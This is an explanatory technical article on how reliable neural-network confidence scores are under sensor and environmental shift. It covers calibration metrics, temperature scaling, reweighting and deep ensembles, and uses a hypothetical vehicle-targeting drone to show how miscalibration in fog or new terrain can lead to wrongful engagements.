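# Reliability of neural network uncertainty estimates under sensor and environmental shift

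## Confidence scores, calibration and abstention

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an aerial photograph of a vehicle, to one of a fixed list of classes. It also outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that tries to make these scores match how often the answers are right, so that answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. This matters most where a person or machine acts on the score. When the score is low, a hospital can pass the diagnosis to a doctor, a self-driving car can rely on its other sensors, and a weapon can hold fire. All these uses assume that engineers checked the score in conditions similar to those in which the machine works.

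In war, the data a model encounters often differ from its training data. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One in December 2021, reported a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force about an experimental target recogniser. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. They then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson gave round figures and no test size, so they show only roughly how far confidence exceeded accuracy.

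A hypothetical drone has a camera and a network that sorts vehicles into four classes: tank, armoured personnel carrier, military truck and civilian vehicle. When the network's confidence score is at least 0.95, the drone acts on the network's answer, engaging vehicles classed as military and leaving alone those classed as civilian. Below 0.95, it holds fire whatever the answer.

The Pentagon has funded work on a similar but unarmed drone. In *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024) describe a surveillance drone that classifies vehicles as friendly, adversary or civilian, then either follows them or continues scanning. They assign a penalty of 50 to following a friendly vehicle, 75 to following a civilian and 100 to ignoring an adversary, and the software picks the action with the lower expected penalty. If the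 network assigns a probability of 0.5 each to adversary and civilian, the expected penalty is 37.5 for following and 50 for scanning, so the drone follows. If the probabilities are 0.4 for adversary and 0.6 for civilian, the expected penalties are 45 and 40, so it scans. A change of 0.1 in the estimated probability is therefore enough to change the drone's action, and no person checks the estimate first.

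### From an image to a score

The last layer of a classifying network outputs one number per class, which engineers call a logit. Logits can have any size and either sign; a larger one means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. With logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}.$$

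The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. Suppose the drone's network outputs logits of 6 for tank, 2 for armoured carrier, 1 for military truck and 0 for civilian vehicle. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of "tank" is 403.4/414.5, or 0.97, and the drone engages. If the tank logit were 5, the probability would be 0.93 and the drone would hold fire. If the logit were 9, the probability would be 0.999.

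The usual confidence score is the highest of these probabilities. The theoretical case for it comes from training, which adjusts the network to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites a standard result that the expected NLL is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. So with unlimited data and perfect training, the highest probability would be the chance of being right.

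Once a large network correctly classifies nearly all the images in its finite training set, further training can still lower the NLL by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, and nothing in the training data counteracts this. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same images got worse, because the network's probabilities became more overconfident. This result comes from 2017 networks and does not establish how later designs behave.

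In experiments, the highest probability has also been a decent way to sort answers, but a poor estimate of the chance that any one of them was right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, compared this score for right and wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, but the wrong answers still had an average score of 0.80. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average score of 0.91.

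### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when score and frequency agree. If $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat P$ the score, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model's scores are calibrated, a fraction $p$ of the answers with score $p$ are right. For example, of 100 answers scored 0.8, 80 are right.

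If the drone's scores are calibrated, its answers scored at or above 0.95 are right as often as their average score, which is at least 0.95. If it acts only on those answers, then over the long run at most one action in twenty rests on a wrong answer. This limit on errors is all that a confidence threshold provides, and it holds only to the extent that the scores are calibrated.

The probability in the definition is taken over a population of images and labels, so calibration is a property of a model under particular conditions. A change in those conditions can make the model poorly calibrated even if the model itself is unchanged. Calibration also describes only the average accuracy at a given score. If half of the vehicles scored 0.95 are in open desert, where 99% of the model's answers are right, and half are at the edge of woodland, where 91% are, the model is calibrated at that score.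 But in operations along the woodland, it will err nearly twice as often as the score implies.

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ with similar scores, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

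Suppose 80 of 100 detections scored 0.9 are correct, and 60 of 100 scored 0.6 are correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, and each group holds half of the detections, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. This average doesn't show that all of the error is in the high-scoring group, which is closest to where the drone would act. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group, is 0.1.

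Evaluators often report the Brier score and NLL alongside ECE. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, averaged over classes and images. NLL, averaged over test images, penalises confident errors heavily: an image adds 4.6 to the sum if its true class received a probability of 0.01, but only 0.05 if it received 0.95. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best expected value by outputting the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a model can bring it to zero with uninformative predictions.

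### Two sources of uncertainty

A low confidence score can have different causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they can look up the word, while nothing can tell them the result of the toss in advance. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input itself, as when a tank is only five pixels wide in the drone's camera image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when a sharp picture shows a vehicle type missing from the training set.

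The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the sensors. Two vehicles that look identical in daylight may differ clearly in a thermal image, so uncertainty that is aleatoric for a drone with one camera may disappear when engineers add another sensor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general point with two overlapping classes that become separable once the data include a second feature.

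Researchers commonly put numbers on the distinction with entropy, a quantity that is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Write $p(y\mid\theta)$ for the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$, and average over the many sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y\mid\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\bigl[p(y\mid\theta)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(\theta; y)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

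The last term, the mutual information between weights and answer, is large when the candidate networks each make confident predictions that contradict one another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that machine-learning research uses several conflicting definitions of both "aleatoric" and "epistemic", so a published "epistemic" figure may not measure the uncertainty that more data would remove.

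More training data may not reduce epistemic uncertainty if it comes from the wrong conditions, so the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce needs correcting for a weapon. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden coin decides the labels in region B but doesn't affect those in region A, and all the training data come from region A. The uncertainty about region B stays at exactly one bit however much data is collected from region A, but one observation from region B removes it. If a small share of the data comes from region B, the uncertainty shrinks, but hardly at all until the number of samples reaches roughly one divided by that share. Similarly, another million desert images may not improve the drone's performance in snow, while a modest number of snow images could improve it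 a lot.

A single softmax score does not distinguish uncertainty caused by a poor image from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar object. The difference affects how to respond to a low score, because flying closer may help the network classify a blurred tank but will not help it classify a type of vehicle it has never learned.

### Abstention

Holding fire below 0.95 makes the drone what researchers call a selective classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a pair $(f,g)$: the classifier $f$ gives the answer, and the selection function $g(x)$ equals 1 if the score of input $x$ reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Where $g(x)=0$ the system abstains. Two quantities describe how well this works. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts, and selective risk is the share of errors among the answers it acts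 on:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Here are invented figures for 1,000 vehicles seen by the drone:

| Threshold | Answers acted on | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.150 |
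| 0.80 | 700 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.060 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.015 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. A designer can fix the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk, though choosing the fixed value for a weapon is a separate question. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both approaches.

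Abstention can work very well in familiar conditions. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and used an algorithm to choose a confidence threshold for a target risk of 1%. The system answered on 79% of held-out images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. Their method guarantees at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true risk exceeds the computed bound, but the proof requires that the images seen in use come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

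Selective risk in this form also gives every error the same weight, so mistaking a tank for an armoured carrier counts as much as mistaking a school bus for a tank.

### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose that 70% of the vehicles in some area are military trucks, and that a model ignores the image and always answers "military truck" with a score of 0.70. The model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores are useless for abstention because they are all the same. A threshold of 0.70 or lower accepts every answer, including the 30% that are wrong, and any higher threshold rejects every answer. Ovadia and colleagues use such a base-rate model to show why a low calibration error does not make predictions informative.

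Another network could also be right 70% of the time, but score all its right answers 0.99 and all its wrong answers 0.97. Its average score would be 0.984, making it grossly overconfident, and at a threshold of 0.95 the drone would act on all of its errors. Yet its scores rank the answers perfectly, so at a threshold of 0.98 the drone would act on 70% of vehicles without error. No model with 70% accuracy can do better. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use this ideal as their benchmark, a model that accepts all of its right answers before any of its wrong ones.

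Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change which answers the system accepts at a given coverage, so the errors among them stay the same. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard recalibration method improved ECE but left the distance from the ideal curve largely unchanged.

Calibration still matters for the drone because its threshold is a fixed number, and recalibration moves answers' confidence scores across it. The possible combinations of risk and coverage depend on how the scores rank the answers, but calibration determines which combination a threshold of 0.95 produces.

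### Kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to train and calibrate a model and the data it meets in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and classes $y$, so that $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. The two main causes it names are changes in the world, over time or between places, and biased data collection. Biased collection is a serious problem for military data because, according to the Defense One report, pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians from every angle.

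Fog lowers contrast, snow covers a vehicle's outline, and new terrain puts an unfamiliar background behind it. Sensor settings also change the image. A higher gain amplifies noise along with the signal, and a longer exposure brightens the picture and blurs whatever moves. In radar, much of the echo comes from edges and corners that face the antenna, so the same tank produces a different pattern from another viewing angle. In all these cases, the image changes but the vehicle does not. Many researchers, including Ovadia and colleagues, call this covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve that term for problems in which the input determines the class, as spending behaviour determines fraud. A vehicle's type determines its image, so fog would count as concept shift under their definitions. Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on images from the original conditions did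 not guarantee good calibration on degraded ones.

Prior probability shift is a change in the proportions of the classes when each class still looks just as it did in training. It can make confidence scores much less accurate. For example, suppose a drone's network distinguishes only military from civilian vehicles and was calibrated on equal numbers of each. A score of 0.95 for "military" then means that the image is 19 times as likely to come from a military vehicle as from a civilian one. If the drone is sent to a town where one vehicle in ten is military, the odds become 19 to 9, and the true probability behind a score of 0.95 falls to 0.68. About one engagement in three at that score would hit a civilian vehicle, even in clear weather with a working camera.

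Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and class. For example, a pickup truck with a tarpaulin over its bed may no longer be a civilian vehicle once militias start hiding mounted guns that way, and a captured armoured carrier looks the same but now belongs to the other side. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues regarded concept shift as the hardest of the shifts that researchers had tackled. They considered the problem impossible to solve when the mix of inputs or classes changes as well, and a move to a new front in a new season could easily cause both changes.

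**Unknown objects.** A combine harvester fits none of the classes that a recogniser of military vehicles might have learned, so it is one kind of out-of-distribution input. Softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, because the formula has no option for "none of these". Any military class would be a wrong answer, so calibration in the usual sense does not apply, and the best outcome is a score low enough for the drone to abstain. Ovadia and colleagues showed letters to networks trained only on digits, and most of the methods they compared returned high scores.

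## Temperature scaling: one correction fitted in known conditions

The most common repair for an overconfident network changes its scores and leaves the network itself alone. Guo and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as temperature scaling, a one-parameter version of an older method called Platt scaling. Engineers set aside labelled images that played no part in training, run the finished network on them and record the logits. They then divide all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

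$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out labels, using a search that takes a fraction of a second. The system then applies this fixed $T$ to every later image.

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. With $T = 1.5$, the drone's logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. The score for "tank" drops from 0.97 to 0.89, so the drone does not fire. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. The ranking of answers by score barely changes.

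Temperature scaling works very well in known conditions. Guo and colleagues fitted it to 5,000 held-out images and cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which fits a whole matrix of numbers to the same images, overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.5%. Another variant fitted a separate factor for each class, but the factors came out nearly equal. The networks' logits were all inflated by about the same proportion, so a single number could correct them. Guo and colleagues state that the training, held-out and test images must come from the same distribution for the method to work.

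### A frozen temperature in fog

Take the simpler version of the drone's network that distinguishes only military from civilian vehicles. With two classes, the score depends only on the margin, meaning the difference between the two logits. A margin of 4.5 gives an uncorrected score of 0.99. Suppose that only about 95% of such answers are right in clear weather, so the engineers arrive at $T = 1.5$. The corrected score is

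$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4.5/1.5}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95,$$

and the drone engages if the answer is "military".

In fog, perhaps only 75% of answers with this margin are right. A score of 0.75 requires $4.5/T = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the correct temperature is about 4.1. The drone still divides by 1.5, reports a score of 0.95 and engages, although one in four of these answers is wrong. Nothing in the procedure reveals the problem, because the engineers computed $T$ from clear-weather labels and the drone has no labels in flight to compare its logits with.

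Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives when a frozen temperature fails for another kind of network. A graph neural network classifies items that are linked to one another, such as accounts that exchange payments, by combining each item's data with its neighbours' data. In Bahi's two-class model, the margin follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other, and the same variance $s^2$ for both. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer with margin $t$ is right:

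$$P(\text{right}\mid t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa t}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

The network's score is the same expression with $\kappa = 1$. The network is overconfident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1, and in both cases a further temperature of $1/\kappa$ corrects every score exactly. In the fog example, the frozen temperature of 1.5 reduces the margin from 4.5 to 3, but the accuracy corresponds to a margin of 1.10. So $\kappa$ is 0.37, and the temperature needs to be 2.7 times higher, or 4.1.

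Extra noise in the inputs raises $s^2$ but does not change $m$, so in this model it can only cause overconfidence. If noise doubles the variance of a calibrated network's margins, answers scored 0.95 are right 81% of the time. The network also becomes overconfident when fewer links join items of the same class, because the averaged signal weakens, and it becomes underconfident when more links do.

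Bahi also added noise to five real graphs. A single temperature fitted with labels from the noisy data brought the ECE to 0.024 or less on all five. The temperature fitted before the noise was added left the ECE between 0.05 and 0.21 on four of them, and on one graph the ECE was higher than with no correction (0.206 against 0.145). Bahi then tried to find the new temperature without labels, by estimating the network's accuracy from its scores and from how often its answers changed when the inputs did. On one graph the estimated accuracy was 0.81 but the true accuracy was 0.38, and the ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

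The relation between $\kappa$ and the temperature applies to any two-class image network whose margins form two mirror-image bell curves, because its derivation uses only those curves. In graphs, the curves come from averaging over many neighbours, but nothing guarantees them for photographs. Even for deep graph networks, Bahi expects the formulas to hold only qualitatively.

Fog also affects images in ways other than adding noise. If it halved both the mean and the spread of the margins, $\kappa$ would double and the scores would be too low. If it made every vehicle look more like a military truck, both curves would move in the same direction. No temperature could correct that, because dividing by $T$ scales both classes' margins equally. The analysis therefore explains how a frozen temperature can fail on images, but it does not predict the size of the error, or even its direction, for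 a given kind of weather.

### Several conditions at once

Including foggy images when fitting $T$ can make the scores wrong in both conditions. Suppose half of the answers with a margin of 4.5 come from clear weather, where 95% are right, and half from fog, where 75% are right. Together 85% are right, which corresponds to a temperature of 2.6 and a score of 0.85 in both conditions. This score is ten points too high in fog and ten points too low in clear weather, where the drone now abstains on these answers. If fog calls for a temperature of 4.1 at every margin, foggy answers that just reach a score of 0.95 are right only 87% of the time. The pooled test data would still show good calibration, because the two errors cancel.

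In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature to pooled images from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five severity grades. The pool covered 76 conditions, including the undamaged originals. The scores were well calibrated on the pooled images but much less well calibrated on individual conditions, such as the strongest random noise.

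Their remedy is to fit a separate temperature for each condition and then learn to predict it from the image. They take the network's internal features, the numbers that enter its last layer, and fit a linear formula that maps them to the temperature of the condition each image came from. In use, the formula assigns a temperature to each new image without being told the weather. With one standard network, they measured the average ECE on conditions they had left out of the fitting:

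| Images | Uncorrected | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Cells under a microscope, new experiments | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Landmarks, new photo collections | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

The method needs labelled data from every condition used in the fitting. For the drone, that means photographs of known vehicles in fog, snow and dust, taken with the sensor settings it will use. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work when the new condition resembles one of the old ones or a mixture of them. The linear formula also returns a temperature for an image that resembles none of them, such as a vehicle behind burning oil, but there is no reason to trust that temperature.

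### Temperatures that depend on unfamiliarity

Density-aware methods try to do without labels from each condition. They measure how unusual an image's internal features are compared with those of the training data, and adjust the temperature accordingly. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, applied this to two detectors for self-driving cars, one using cameras and one using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They fit a statistical model to the features of correctly detected training objects. For a new object with features $z$, let $d(z)$ be the density under that model, standardised to average zero on the calibration data. The temperature is

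$$T(z) = T\,\bigl[1+\gamma\tanh\bigl(s\,d(z)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where the fitted number $s$ sets how strongly the temperature reacts to density, and $\gamma$ limits the change.

Density-aware temperatures only slightly reduced the camera detector's average gap between score and accuracy. Across artificial snow, fog, motion blur, brightness and darkness, the gap was 10.3% with ordinary temperatures, one per class, and 9.7% with density-aware ones. It fell from 10.7% to 10.5% in snow and from 8.4% to 8.1% in fog. The improvement was largest in darkness, from 11.2% to 9.1%. Platt scaling, which adds an offset to the rescaling, did better than either, with an average of 8.0%, although it ignores density.

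One reason is that the correction is limited. Beemelmanns and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.2 to keep outliers from causing extreme changes, so the temperature can move by at most 20% either way. The drone's temperature could rise from 1.5 to only 1.8, but it needs to be 4.1 in the fog. Its score at a margin of 4.5 would fall to 0.92, still far above the true 0.75. But doubling $\gamma$ made little difference in their tests, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. They also fitted $s$ on undamaged data, which contain few very unfamiliar objects and so provide little evidence of how quickly accuracy falls as density falls.

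### Reweighting the old data

Importance weighting uses unlabelled images from the field, which a drone can collect on its first flights over a new area. It fits the temperature on the old labelled images but gives more weight to those that resemble the new conditions. Each image $x$ has weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its density in the old conditions and $q(x)$ is its density in the new ones. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the weighted calibration loss on the old data equals the ordinary loss on the new data if the probability of each class given the image stays the same.

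Nobody knows these densities for photographs, so Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If this classifier gives a labelled image a probability $g$ of being old, the image's weight is $(1-g)/g$. A slightly hazy calibration image with $g = 0.2$ gets a weight of 4, and a sharp desert image with $g = 0.8$ gets a weight of 0.25.

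The method needs overlap between old and new conditions. If the calibration set contains no image that could have been taken in thick fog, no choice of weights can correct for thick fog. If the overlap is only partial, a few hazy images may carry most of the weight and effectively determine the temperature. Park and colleagues prove an error bound in which the second classifier's excess error is multiplied by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. For $U = 10$ that factor is 14,641. To keep the weights small, they also train the network's features so that old and new images are hard to tell apart.

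Reweighting also cannot correct prior probability shift, such as when the drone moves to a town with few military vehicles, because the same picture then has different class probabilities.

### The expectation-consistency loss

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that matching the old and new images overall is more than calibration requires. If $S$ is the network's score and the class probabilities $P(y\mid x)$ stay the same, a calibrated network remains calibrated exactly when, for every score $s$,

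$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[P(y\mid x)\mid S=s\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[P(y\mid x)\mid S=s\bigr].$$

Images with the same score must, on average, be equally likely to belong to the class in both conditions. In the earlier desert and woodland example, the landscape can change a great deal without harming calibration, as long as the easy desert images and the harder woodland ones stay in balance at each score.

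Dong and colleagues turn this condition into a training penalty. They add an output layer that estimates $P(y\mid x)$. During training, they group old and new images by score, compare the average estimates in each group and penalise the differences. This requires labelled old images, unlabelled new ones and retraining the network, so it is a much larger intervention than changing one number.

They tested it on digits, training on two collections and testing on a third. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. TransCal is an importance-weighting method that *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) groups with that of Park and colleagues. The last column shows what was possible with labels from the new collection. All figures are ECE for the same small network:

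| New collection | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | TransCal | Expectation consistency | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3% | 27.7% | 26.9% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| USPS | 22.9% | 22.7% | 21.8% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| SVHN | 61.9% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 21.5% | 1.0% |

Temperature scaling and TransCal barely reduced the error here. The new loss removed about two thirds of it, but the average gap was still 8 to 22 points, so a score of 0.95 would not justify engaging a target. The extra output layer is a likely weakness because it learns only from old labels. If its estimates are too high for foggy images, the penalty aligns the scores with the wrong averages. Like importance weighting, the method also excludes shifts that change the class probabilities themselves.

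### How the corrections compare on real shifts

Much of this evidence comes from artificially damaged photographs or from digits. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, most with naturally occurring shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. They left out multi-domain scaling because they consider its need for labelled data from several suitable conditions highly impractical. They did test an earlier density-aware method, which helped substantially when the mammography scanner changed, made little difference on several other tasks, and worsened some corrections on tissue slides with a different stain.

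Adding images unrelated to any of the tasks to the calibration set is a much cruder step, but it helped single models more reliably. Roschewitz and colleagues enlarged the set by about a tenth with photographs of textures. With these images, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a recent method designed to handle it. When they gave the methods the same access to such images, they found no significant differences between the methods.

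On several tasks the extra images also made calibration worse in the original conditions. This would be expected if the images simply raise the temperature, because a higher temperature lowers all scores, including those that were already accurate. A drone corrected this way would engage less often in fog, but it would also hold fire more often in clear weather when its answer was correct.

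## Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout: uncertainty from disagreement

Temperature scaling starts from the output of one network, whereas deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout compare several answers for the same image. Deep ensembles use several separate networks, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random changes. Networks trained on the same photographs should give similar answers for similar photographs, but the training data do not determine how they respond to an unfamiliar image. If their answers differ, the average score falls and the drone holds fire.

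### How a deep ensemble works

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the standard recipe. Engineers choose one network design, create $M$ copies with different random starting weights, and train each copy on all the training data in a different random order. The recommended number is five. The copies end up as different networks that fit the data about equally well. In use, every member classifies the image, and the software averages their probabilities for each class $k$:

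$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}.$$

The highest average is the ensemble's confidence score.

On ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The NLL fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79, so five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

The entropy of a prediction is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, measured in bits. For an ensemble, the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty becomes

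$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where $I$ is now the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. Here are three invented cases for the version of the drone that distinguishes only military from civilian vehicles:

| Members' scores for "military" | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
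|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.30, 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.904 | 0.643 | 0.261 |
| 0.68 from all five | 0.68 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0 |
| 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.004 |

In the first case, three members favour "military" and two favour "civilian", and the drone abstains. It also abstains in the second case, where the members agree that the image is ambiguous. The confidence score is the same in both cases, which differ only in how much the members disagree. In the third case, suppose the vehicle is a civilian lorry. All five members wrongly classify it as military, their average is above 0.95, and the drone engages. A separate limit on disagreement would not stop it either, because the disagreement is close to zero.

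A threshold of 0.95 on the average comes close to requiring unanimity. The five scores can fall short of 1 by a combined total of at most 0.25, so a single member scoring below 0.75 makes the drone hold fire, even if the other four score 1.

### Errors that the members share

The drone engages on a wrong answer only if every member gives the wrong class a probability of at least 0.75. Suppose each member does this on 10% of foggy images. All five would then do so on one image in 100,000 if their errors were independent, but on one in ten if the same images misled every member. An ensemble's protection in fog depends almost entirely on where the true rate falls between these two figures, which tests in clear weather do not reveal.

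The five networks probably share some errors. If most military trucks in the training photographs stood on dirt tracks and most civilian lorries on asphalt, all five can learn to rely on the road surface. If the drone's software sharpens foggy pictures before classifying them, all five receive the same artefacts. Using different starting weights also doesn't compensate for conditions missing from the training set, such as snow.

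Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits. The members disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, but agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. The equivalent for the drone is a civilian vehicle with the outline of a military truck.

The usual ways of making ensemble members more different have worked poorly. One is to train each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct images, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made the ensemble worse. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that encouraging large networks to disagree is at best suboptimal and can do harm. One likely reason is that when most members are already right, they can disagree more only by giving wrong or less certain answers.

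Combining different network designs has not solved the problem either. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) built ensembles of four from 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. They grouped networks with similar accuracy but often different designs, though all the networks for a given task had been trained on the same photographs. On shifted images, these ensembles did no better than expected from their performance on the original images.

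### Do ensembles detect ignorance?

The usual explanation for the success of ensembles is that disagreement among the networks shows what they have not learned. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added members in the experiment with letters, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose, which fits this explanation. Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble outperforms its individual members but dispute this explanation.

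Researchers trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members, and measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities. They tested the ensembles on newly collected photographs of the same classes and on artificially damaged images. Disagreement was higher on these shifted images, but so was each member's own uncertainty. When they compared images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on original and shifted images. Disagreement therefore added little information about shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. If fog leaves all five members too confident, this result gives no reason to expect unusual disagreement among them.

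Abe and colleagues then examined what the variance measures. When the Brier score is summed over classes, the ensemble's score is lower, and so better, than its members' average by exactly the variance, whichever class is correct. In the drone's first case, if the vehicle is military, the members' Brier scores average 0.354 and the ensemble's is 0.205. The difference is the variance, 0.149.

Abe and colleagues found that a larger network brought much the same improvement as an ensemble on the same images. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of it. Their image-by-image gains over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the new ones. Abe and colleagues would expect about the same correlation between two equally good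 ensembles. They concluded that high disagreement marks images on which a larger network would do better, which is different from marking images unlike the training data.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for random feature models, simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. If each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members is the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. If the features follow a normal distribution, this variance is also proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty, but with more realistic features the two can differ greatly. The proof applies to models that predict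 a number and use little or no regularisation, so it supports the experimental finding about classifiers but does not establish it.

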